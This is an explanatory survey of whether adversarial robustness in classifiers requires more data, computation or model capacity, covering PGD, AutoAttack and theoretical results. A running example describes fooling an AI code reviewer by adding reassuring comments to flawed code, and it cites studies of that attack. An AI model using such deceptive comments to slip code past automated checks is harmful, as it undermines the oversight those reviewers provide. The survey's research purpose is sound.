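# Whether adversarial robustness requires larger and more general models

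## What adversarial robustness is, and what "larger" and "more general" mean

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change that no person would notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers know how to train models that resist such changes, but they have given several accounts of what this resistance requires: more training data, more computation, a bigger model, or a model that encodes more than its one task seems to need.

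The question also matters outside image research. For example, a code-review model might read each file a programmer submits and mark it safe or unsafe. In its training files, comments (notes for human readers, which the computer skips) such as "input already validated" usually appeared beside safe code, so the model rates code as less dangerous when such a comment is present. This shortcut makes the model more accurate on ordinary files, but a programmer who wants to get a flaw past the model can add the comment without fixing the code.

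Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts on the company's platform with comments assuring an AI auditor that the code was harmless. Findings differ on how well this works. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found no significant effect from reassuring comments, but Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models accept a tool's false assurances more readily than its false alarms.

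A reviewer of this sort is a narrow service, a system built and deployed for one bounded task. It can stay small if training on a few thousand examples of deceptive comments is enough for it to withstand a determined author. But if that requires a large model with broad training, a small specialised reviewer is unsafe wherever authors have a motive to cheat.

### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a model get it wrong. The limits are needed because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In Thornton's test, for instance, the attacker could write any plausible comment but could not change the executable code, and knew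 that a language model would read the file but not which one.

For images the limits are numerical. A picture is a list of numbers $x$, and the attacker adds a second list $\delta$ of the same length. Two ways of measuring the size of $\delta$ dominate the field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity measure is the largest single change, while the l-2 measure is the ordinary geometric length of all the changes together. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers with the usual limits on these measures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the l-infinity limit is 8/255. The attacker may change all of the pixels' red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, but none by more than 8. The l-2 limit is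 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker could reach the l-2 limit by changing one value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 out of 255. On the leaderboard, the attacker also has full knowledge of the model, which researchers call the white-box setting.

These limits are more convenient than realistic. Croce and colleagues themselves call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Code has no equally natural way to measure the size of a change, since one added sentence may matter more than a hundred renamed variables.

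With a threat model in place, two kinds of error come apart. Write $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the correct label, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then, averaging over the inputs that the classifier will meet,

$$\text{standard error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

$$\text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

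The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses $\delta$ separately for each input after seeing both the input and the model. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since the attacker may do nothing ($\delta = 0$), robust error is never below standard error. Wrong answers therefore count as errors even if no perturbation changes them. For example, a code reviewer that flags every file will never change its verdict because of a comment, but it is wrong about every safe file, which raises both its standard error and its robust error.

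Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, points out that it is easy to train classifiers to withstand small random changes, but not small changes chosen to fool them. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones do. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the two kinds of classifier, reports that recent models have narrowed this gap but it remains substantial, especially on the harder dataset CIFAR-100.

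### Training against an attacker

The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that a simulated attacker alters afresh as training goes on. It amounts to two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $L$ is the loss, a smooth penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that makes the loss largest, and in the outer problem, the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to make that largest loss small.

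Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, each step here is meant to increase the loss. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the green value of some pixel is 100. In each round, the program runs the picture through the network and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value a short step, say 2, in the direction that raises the loss, so the green value might go to 102. If any value is now more than 8 from where it began, or outside the range from 0 to 255, the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value. After four rounds in the same direction, the green value is 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. Under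 an l-2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is within the limit.

After the last round, the trainer makes one ordinary update to the parameters using the altered picture and its original, correct label, then starts again with another picture. Each round takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, so ten rounds per update make training take roughly eleven times as much computation. This extra training doesn't make the finished model larger or slower to run, although experiments often increase training computation and model size together.

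### Why a robustness figure is an upper bound

If an attack fools a classifier on 40 pictures out of 100, robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 60%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might fool the classifier on some of the remaining 60. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard (no known method avoids an explosion of cases) even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that a certain share of inputs is safe, but they often understate robustness by a wide margin.

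A classifier can look robust under a weak attack and fail under a stronger one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 81.3% of unaltered pictures. A version of PGD that followed the usual loss lowered this only to 79.7%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. The classifier's internal scores were so large that the computer rounded the slope of the loss to zero almost everywhere, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

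Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, so that nobody has to tune it for each new defence. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's output scores. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. Square Attack searches at random, using the output scores but no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64% to zero. A well-known CIFAR-10 network that relied on plain adversarial training fell only from 47% to 44%, which is a large part of why researchers trust that method.

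Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimal test. The *RobustBench* leaderboard relies on it but excludes some types of model that standard attacks handle badly, such as those with random components. It also invites adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a specific defence. Researchers still use both AutoAttack and *RobustBench*. *VanillaBench* calls *RobustBench* the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack.

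This matters when comparing models of different sizes. If a small network scores 45% and a large one 55% under the same weak attack, the large one may be more robust, or it may only have flatter slopes. The same caution applies to code review. Thornton wrote the misleading comments in advance and did not revise them in response to a model's answers, so the near-zero effect may not hold against an attacker who keeps revising them.

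### Three explanations of the difficulty

Why is a robust classifier so much harder to obtain than an accurate one? One answer is that for many tasks none exists. Nakkiran sets this aside for images on the ground that people seem to classify them robustly. That is a fair argument for existence, though a human brain is neither small nor narrow, and so it gives no comfort to anyone hoping for a small robust model. If robust classifiers do exist, Nakkiran finds three explanations in the literature:

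- Learning a robust classifier takes more data. Its sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, is higher.
- Learning one takes more computation. The data may be enough to single out a good classifier, while no feasible procedure can find it.
- The robust classifier is itself more complex. It needs more capacity, so no setting of a small model's parameters would do, however much data and computing time the trainer had.

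Data and computation are needed to learn a robust classifier. Complexity is a property of the task, so a task that requires a complex classifier would still require one even if no learning were needed. The three explanations suggest different remedies. The code-review company would collect more misleading comments if data were the obstacle, train for longer or use a better training method if computation were, and buy a bigger model only if complexity were. Nakkiran constructs tasks on which the complexity explanation is provably true, which shows that it can hold but not that it holds for photographs or code.

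The explanations can overlap. Nakkiran gives the example of a robust network that exists but that the usual training procedure fails to find. Adding parameters might then help because large networks are easier to train, even though a small one could have represented the solution. If a bigger network turns out to be more robust, that alone doesn't show whether the extra size was needed to represent the solution or only helped training find it. One way to check is to compress the big robust network afterwards. If a much smaller copy keeps its robust accuracy, the task didn't require the extra size.

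### Three readings of the question

The statement that robustness requires a "larger and more general" model combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. A network could store a separate correction for every known attack, which would make it larger but no more general.

A larger model is one with more parameters. A proof that no network below a certain size can be both accurate and robust on some task would settle the question of size for that task. Experiments can support the claim that robustness requires larger models if they vary only size and keep the data, training method and threat model fixed. Leaderboards seldom do this. In the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues printed, the top two entries used the same network and extra photographs but different training methods, and reached 66.6% and 65.9% robust accuracy. The third entry used a deeper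 network, with synthetic images instead of the extra photographs, and reached 64.6%. Because the data and training method changed along with depth, its lower score is not evidence for or against the claim.

A representation is a model's internal encoding of its input, and it is general if it is useful for many tasks besides the one at hand. To test for this, researchers can fit a simple classifier for an unrelated task on a robust model's encodings, then compare the result with that of an equally accurate model that is not robust. Croce and colleagues list transfer to new tasks among the uses of robust models, which suggests that these models' representations are general to some degree. But general representations may accompany robustness without being required for it. Evidence that broad pretraining makes models more robust would not prove necessity either, since there may be other ways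 to make them robust. A single model that is robust at its own task, but whose encodings are useless for any other, would refute the claim that robustness requires general representations, though not weaker claims about how the two are related.

Finally, general reasoning is the ability to work through an unfamiliar problem in steps. Given a false comment that another function has already checked the input, a reviewer with this ability would look for the check and notice that it is missing. Evidence that robustness depends on this ability would be that attacks succeed less often when the same model is given more inference-time compute, that is, more computation on each input with its parameters unchanged. Evidence against would be a narrow mechanism that protects equally well, which is trivial to build for some threat models. If an attacker can change only comments, a program that deletes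 every comment before the model sees the file prevents the attacker from influencing the verdict, although the reviewer also loses any useful information in honest comments. Nakkiran writes that in one of the invented tasks, a robust classifier cannot rely on an easy but fragile clue and "has to in some sense actually solve the problem". That problem is to compute one fixed function, which may take a vast amount of computation but requires no other ability.

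## 2017 to 2019: first evidence that robust models need more capacity and more data

The claim that a robust model must be larger goes back to experiments in which researchers varied a network's width while keeping the data and the attack the same. A year later, three of the same researchers argued that the training set was also too small. They proved that, for a simple task, no model of any size could make up for the missing examples.

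### Networks of growing width

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) begins with a geometrical argument. In a two-dimensional illustration, the training examples are points of two colours, separated by a straight line. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. A robust boundary has to pass between the squares, but a straight line that separates the points may cut through several of them. A curved boundary could avoid them all, but it requires a more complex classifier.

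The drawing shows only that this can happen, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether it does with real pictures. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white. Their smallest network had two layers of filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture), with 2 filters in the first and 4 in the second, followed by a layer of 64 units. They then kept doubling these numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

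The small networks learned the digits well from ordinary pictures, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same answer. That answer is right for about one digit in ten, with or without an attacker. Larger networks avoided this, and their loss on attacked pictures kept falling as their size increased. The final MNIST network, with layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units, correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% of digits under the strongest attack tried, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points.

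For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared two versions of a standard image network, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. Because a layer's weights connect every input channel to every output channel, the wide version has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Each version was trained separately on ordinary pictures, on pictures altered by a one-step attack, and on pictures altered by seven steps of PGD. The attacks could change each pixel's color values by at most 8 out of 255.

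| Network | Trained on | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary pictures | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | ordinary pictures | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | one-step attack | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Wide | one-step attack | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, extra width barely improved accuracy against PGD. Training against the one-step attack did not help either. The wide network correctly classified 95.1% of images altered by that attack but none altered by PGD, because it had fitted the narrow set of changes that one step produces.

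The last two rows are the evidence for capacity, and they show a smaller effect than the paper's phrase "crucial for robustness" suggests. A hundredfold increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. It raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 points under adversarial training, compared with 2.5 points under ordinary training. On this dataset, then, the narrow network could resist the attacker nearly as well as the wide one, but it made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A gap of two points under a single attack is also too small to rely on.

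The collapse on MNIST is more dramatic but harder to interpret, since a robust small network may exist that the usual training procedure failed to find. The large MNIST network gives some reason for caution, because Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer produced three copies of the picture, each cut off at a different brightness, so at least the first layer had far more capacity than its final solution needed. When they built such features in by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test picture.

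### A network that fits its training set and still fails

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a wide, adversarially trained network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under PGD attack. On unseen test pictures, its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training set, though it still classified about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly. This suggests that capacity was not the main obstacle, because one would expect a network limited mainly by capacity to struggle on its training pictures too.

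The network had overfit, learning to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Image networks of this kind seldom overfit much on ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test digits.

The wide CIFAR-10 network in the capacity experiment had enough parameters to be robust on all 50,000 training pictures, so a lack of parameters cannot explain why it failed on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 pictures were too few, and asked whether there could be a task on which robustness provably requires more training examples than accuracy.

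### A task that takes one example to learn and many to learn robustly

Their task has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. One class is centred on a list of means $\mu$ and the other on $-\mu$, and every coordinate also carries random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1) \text{ for each coordinate } j$$

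The means have a typical size of 1, and the learner does not know them. The simplest way to estimate them is to multiply each training example by its label, so that both classes point the same way, and average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then gives a new input the score $w \cdot x = \sum_j w_j x_j$ and answers $+1$ if the score is positive. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, with high probability, if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For 99% robust accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$, the averaging classifier needs at most on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4 and noise below a certain level. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half, the same as always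 answering $+1$.

The second half of that result covers neural networks of any size and any amount of computation. The proof considers what a perfectly rational learner could know after $n$ examples. Given its best guess $m$ for the means, the learner expects new positive inputs to be scattered around $m$ and new negative inputs around $-m$. Few, noisy examples provide weak evidence, so every coordinate of $m$ is small. If all the coordinates are smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then scattered around zero in the same way, and the learner has no information that distinguishes them. The same two changes work against every possible classifier.

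### Why the attacker's changes add up

For the averaging classifier it is easy to see where the extra examples go. An attacker who wants to lower the score of a positive input subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every coordinate with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to every coordinate with a negative one. Each coordinate lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so the total loss is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

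Each weight is a true mean plus leftover noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In the score of an unaltered input, the noise is positive in some coordinates and negative in others, so it largely cancels over thousands of coordinates. It cannot cancel in the attacker's sum, because the absolute value makes every term positive. Noise in the weights therefore has little effect on ordinary inputs but lets an attacker change the score by a large amount.

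Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give exact formulas for both kinds of error. Write $Q(t)$ for the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $t$. Then

$$\text{standard error} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

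The denominator is the spread of the score from one input to the next.

With $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates, a mean of 1 in each, $\sigma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the average score of a positive input is about 10,000 regardless of the number of training examples. With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5, so its average absolute value is about 4.07, and the attacker can subtract $0.5 \times 10{,}000 \times 4.07$, or about 20,300, from the score. This is about twice the average score. With ten examples, the noise in each weight falls to 1.58 and the average absolute weight to 1.51, so the attacker can subtract only about 7,500.

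| Training examples | Average score | Attacker takes away | Spread of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 1,225 | practically zero | 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 935 | practically zero | 0.4% |

A classifier trained on one example is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs but almost always wrong under attack. Training on ten examples makes it reliable in both cases.

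If $d$ grows 10,000-fold to 100,000,000 and $\sigma$ grows to 50, in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example still gives a standard error under 0.01%. But even with a hundred examples, the attacker still succeeds almost every time. Robust error falls to 50% only at about 476 examples, compared with about 4.8 in the smaller task. That is 100 times as many examples for 10,000 times as many coordinates, consistent with square-root scaling. Robust error also falls more steeply in the larger task, because random fluctuations matter less when averaged over more coordinates, and 511 examples bring it below 1%.

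The square root comes from the noise. With one example, the score is about $d$ and its spread about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, so ordinary accuracy stays high as long as $\sigma^2$ is small next to $\sqrt{d}$. More coordinates therefore let the classifier tolerate more noise in each one, but that noise also helps the attacker. When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker's total effect matches the score when $n$ is roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. The number of examples needed to resist the attack therefore grows like $\sqrt{d}$ if $\sigma^2$ does.

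The figures here come from the exact formula because the example lies outside the range in which Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging works. Their lower bound for all algorithms is also far below the number of examples the averaging classifier requires. It rules out success with about 4 examples on the larger task and rules out nothing on the smaller one. The bound shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a usable number for any given dataset.

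In this task, the fragile classifier and the robust one are both lists of $d$ weights, but the robust one has less noise in its weights. Robustness here therefore requires only more data, and a larger network would not help. A more general representation would help only if it brought in information about the means from another source. Schmidt and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that an algorithm with prior information about the right answer could need fewer examples than their bound requires.

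### When one extra step removes the need for data

A small change to the task removes, for some classifiers, the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy and for robustness. In the second task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A classifier that only adds up weighted coordinates again needs many more to be robust, and if the attacker's limit is too large, no number of examples is enough.

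But if the program first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, one example is enough for robust accuracy too. An attacker who can move a coordinate by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Rounding needs no training or parameters. Like deleting the comments from code before a review, it removes the attacker's changes before the input is evaluated.

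MNIST digits are close to black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried rounding their pixel values by replacing the first layer of a network with two fixed brightness cut-offs. The network then needed far fewer training digits to reach the same robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.1, it came close to the best published robustness without adversarial training or any other change. (Mądry and colleagues had failed to build in such features by hand, but their networks were meant for the larger limit of 0.3.) The original network could have learned these cut-offs itself, so fixing them reduced its capacity. At least on MNIST, then, a network can become more robust with less capacity if someone knows the right simplification. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range, the cut-offs made no significant difference.

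To see whether ordinary photographs behave more like the first task or the second, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random portions of three datasets, including SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each portion, they kept the best result over several training limits and network sizes so that they would not mistake a poor choice of either for a lack of data. On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy required many more pictures than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. They also used a larger network on SVHN to cope with the stronger attacks, which suggests that capacity still mattered once data was plentiful.

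Later work has mostly supported the finding about data. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* (2023) and concluded that accurate and robust models need more training examples than models that are only accurate, and that the number depends on the data's dimension and distribution. They also found that most proofs concern very simple artificial data and most experiments concern images. The square-root formula is therefore a poor guide to how many deceptive comments a code-review model would need in training.

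### Examples without labels

The extra data does not have to be labelled. The averaging classifier in the Gaussian task needs more examples to cancel the noise in its weights. After one labelled example, it is right on more than 99.99% of ordinary inputs, so it can label the next ten inputs itself and average them. The result is practically the same robust classifier as if a person had labelled them all.

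Carmon and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the first classifier needs to be right only about two-thirds of the time. Wrong labels cancel part of the signal without changing the average's direction, and enough unlabelled inputs make up for the loss. The procedure needs a constant factor more inputs in total than learning from labelled examples would, but no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires.

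They applied the same idea to photographs. CIFAR-10 is a labelled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. They picked 500,000 other pictures from that collection that looked as if they belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes, labelled them with an ordinary network, and adversarially trained a second network on both sets of pictures. The second network reached 62.5% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, under the strongest of several attacks. The previous best network trained only on the labelled pictures, which used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, reached 55.4%. An ordinary network trained on the same extra pictures had 96.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

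Carmon and colleagues also used a certification method to guarantee accuracy against any attack within 2/255. The guaranteed accuracy was 63.8% when they trained with the extra images and 58.6% without them, so a weak attack cannot explain the whole gain.

On SVHN, labelling the extra pictures added little. Training on 73,000 labelled pictures gave 75.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adding 531,000 pictures without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same pictures with their labels raised it to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled pictures and the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled pictures alone.

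Unlabelled pictures have to resemble the task, and few datasets come with a larger collection from the same source. When half of the extra pictures were irrelevant, the gain in robustness shrank but remained noticeable. The first 100,000 extra pictures produced about half the gain of all 500,000. This suggests diminishing returns, although Carmon and colleagues warn that the trend is hard to interpret because the training was difficult to tune. Later researchers improved on these results with synthetic pictures.

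### When more data makes a model worse

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes cases in which an adversarially trained model performs worse on unaltered inputs as its training set grows. These results do not show that more data raises robust error.

Their main example is again the Gaussian task, with a limit on the size of each weight and the negative of the score as the loss. Adversarial training then sets each coordinate's weight separately. If the label-weighted average of the training examples in that coordinate is larger than $\varepsilon$, the weight goes to its maximum. If the average is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the weight goes to zero, because the attacker could take away more than the coordinate contributes.

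Suppose the true mean is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. With a handful of noisy examples, the average will sometimes exceed 1.5 by chance. The model then uses the coordinate, which helps it on unaltered inputs. With thousands of examples, the average settles near 1 and the model almost always ignores the coordinate. After a possible initial improvement, more data therefore makes the model worse on unaltered inputs. When $\varepsilon$ is well below the mean, more data always helps.

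Min and colleagues also report a middle case, with $\varepsilon$ a little smaller than the mean, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. This does not seem to follow from their training rule, because for any $\varepsilon$ below the mean, a larger training set makes the average more likely to exceed $\varepsilon$, so the loss should only fall. They also prove that more data always hurts under a strong attacker in a two-dimensional task where answers are scored only as right or wrong. They describe this setup as highly simplified and unlikely to suit real problems.

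In the strong-attacker version of the Gaussian task, the learner is right to ignore the coordinates, because the attacker can move each class by more than the distance from its mean to zero. This can make the two classes indistinguishable even to someone who knows the means exactly. No amount of data could produce a robust classifier there, and extra examples only make it clearer to the learner that the coordinates are unsafe. Image benchmarks limit the attacker to much smaller changes, and people still recognise the altered pictures. In the SVHN experiment by Carmon and colleagues, adding unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy by more than 10 points and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.7% to 97.1%.

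## 2018 to 2022: proofs that a robust classifier can have to be more complex than an accurate one

The experiments with wider networks could not show whether a small robust network was impossible or only hard to train. Theorists can settle that question by proof for tasks they design themselves. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups designed tasks on which an accurate classifier is easy to obtain, but a robust one is much larger, much slower to run or impossible for any practical learning algorithm to find. How far these proofs apply to photographs or code depends on how closely real tasks resemble the designed ones.

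### A task on which every weighted sum is fragile

Nakkiran's first task has two equally common classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each of the input's $n$ coordinates equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, independently of the others. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

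With 100,000 coordinates and equal weights, the total for a positive input averages 2,000, with a typical spread of about 316. It falls below zero less than once in a billion inputs. But the attacker can lower it by 50,000, so the classifier is wrong on practically every attacked input. Other weights don't help. The average total is at most $0.02\sum_i |w_i|$, while the attacker can take away $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, which is more whenever $\varepsilon$ is above 0.02. (Nakkiran's proof has 0.01 here, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

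A linear classifier can limit the damage by using fewer coordinates, but it then loses accuracy:

| Coordinates used | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| 100,000 | under one in a billion | practically 100% |

Moving a coordinate by 1/2 doesn't change its sign, so the attacker can't fool a classifier that uses only one coordinate, but that classifier is barely more accurate than guessing. With three coordinates, the attacker can shift the total by 1.5, so the classifier is still correct only if all three agree with the label. Nakkiran proves that equal-weight sums of any set of coordinates have this trade-off. As their standard error approaches zero, their robust error approaches 100%.

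The task itself does not force the trade-off. It is a special case of the Bernoulli task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, and here too, rounding the coordinates before adding them cancels the attack, so robust error equals standard error. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice might likewise come from the kind of classifier researchers use rather than from the data.

At this attack limit, a neural network can do the rounding with two extra units per coordinate, so the robust classifier is only slightly more complex than the fragile one. Nakkiran concedes that this may make the example unsatisfying, and gives a second one in which a small increase in complexity is not enough to make the classifier robust.

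### A faint cue and a hard function

The second task starts from a string $z$ of $n$ random bits and a fixed function $g$ that maps every string to 0 or 1. The label is $y = g(z)$, and the input contains both the string and a faint copy of the label:

$$x = \big(\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z\big)$$

An ordinary classifier can read the first coordinate, ignore the rest and always be right. An attacker who can move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ sets the first one to zero on every input. The classifier then has only $z$ to use, so it has to compute $g$.

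Nakkiran chooses a $g$ that is average-case hard, meaning that no program within a time limit that grows exponentially with $n$ computes it noticeably better than by guessing. A table with one random bit for each possible string can be such a function. A robust classifier exists, because for small attack limits a program could round the coordinates of $z$ back to 0 and 1 and look up the answer. But the table has about a trillion entries for strings of 40 bits, and more entries than the observable universe has atoms for strings of 300 bits. Any classifier within the time limit has a robust error of about one half.

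In this simple version, the coordinate with the label looks different from all the others, which is rarely true of real inputs. In Nakkiran's full version, the input consists of pairs of numbers. Each number on its own is uniformly random between 0 and 1, so only the gap within a pair carries information. In half of the pairs, the gap is $2\varepsilon$ if the label is 1 and zero otherwise, so the attacker can close it by moving both numbers by $\varepsilon$ towards each other. In the other half, the gap is 0.5 or zero depending on one bit of $z$, and the attacker can't make a gap of 0.5 look like a gap of zero, or the reverse, if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8. A simple classifier that checks the label's pairs withstands random noise, as image networks do, but fails against an attacker.

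More data or a better training method would not help on this task, because no small robust classifier exists. Nakkiran calls a function this hard "unlikely to appear in Nature", but a more realistic version of the task needs only a $g$ that is hard for networks of the size in use.

In the code-review example, the faint cue is the comment and $g$ is whether the code is safe. If the reviewer can't trust the comment, it needs enough capacity to judge the code itself. It may need little if the flaws are all of one familiar kind, and much more if a flaw depends on how several files interact.

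Some evidence suggests that trained networks rely on the easiest cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built inputs that contained a simple cue and a complex one, each sufficient to predict the label. In one dataset, they stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled among the test images, but their performance did not change when the vehicles were shuffled. Adversarial training did not fix the problem on the datasets they designed.

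For their artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues chose complex clues that networks learn quickly in practice, so these networks had enough capacity to learn them. A network can therefore be fragile in the way Nakkiran describes even if it would be robust with other parameter values. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that this pattern extends to ordinary datasets.

### Robust classifiers that exist but that no efficient learner can find

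A small, fast robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to find in a practical amount of time. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, where the task is to distinguish a pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from truly random bits.

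If a pseudorandom generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit outputs, at most $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings are outputs, so a random string is almost never close to an output. A classifier with unlimited time could therefore tell outputs from random strings, even after large changes to the input, by checking whether the input lies near any output. Fast classifiers do no better than chance at this task. To make ordinary classification easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that reveals the label, and the attacker then erases that coordinate.

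That makes the robust classifier too slow to run, as in Nakkiran's second task. They get one that is fast but hard to find by using a generator with a secret key, the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone who knows the factors can quickly recognise the generator's outputs. The number of training examples needed to identify the key grows only in proportion to $n$, so data is not the obstacle. But a learner that learned in a reasonable time to classify attacked inputs would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard assumption of cryptography. It says that without the factors, nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo the large number.

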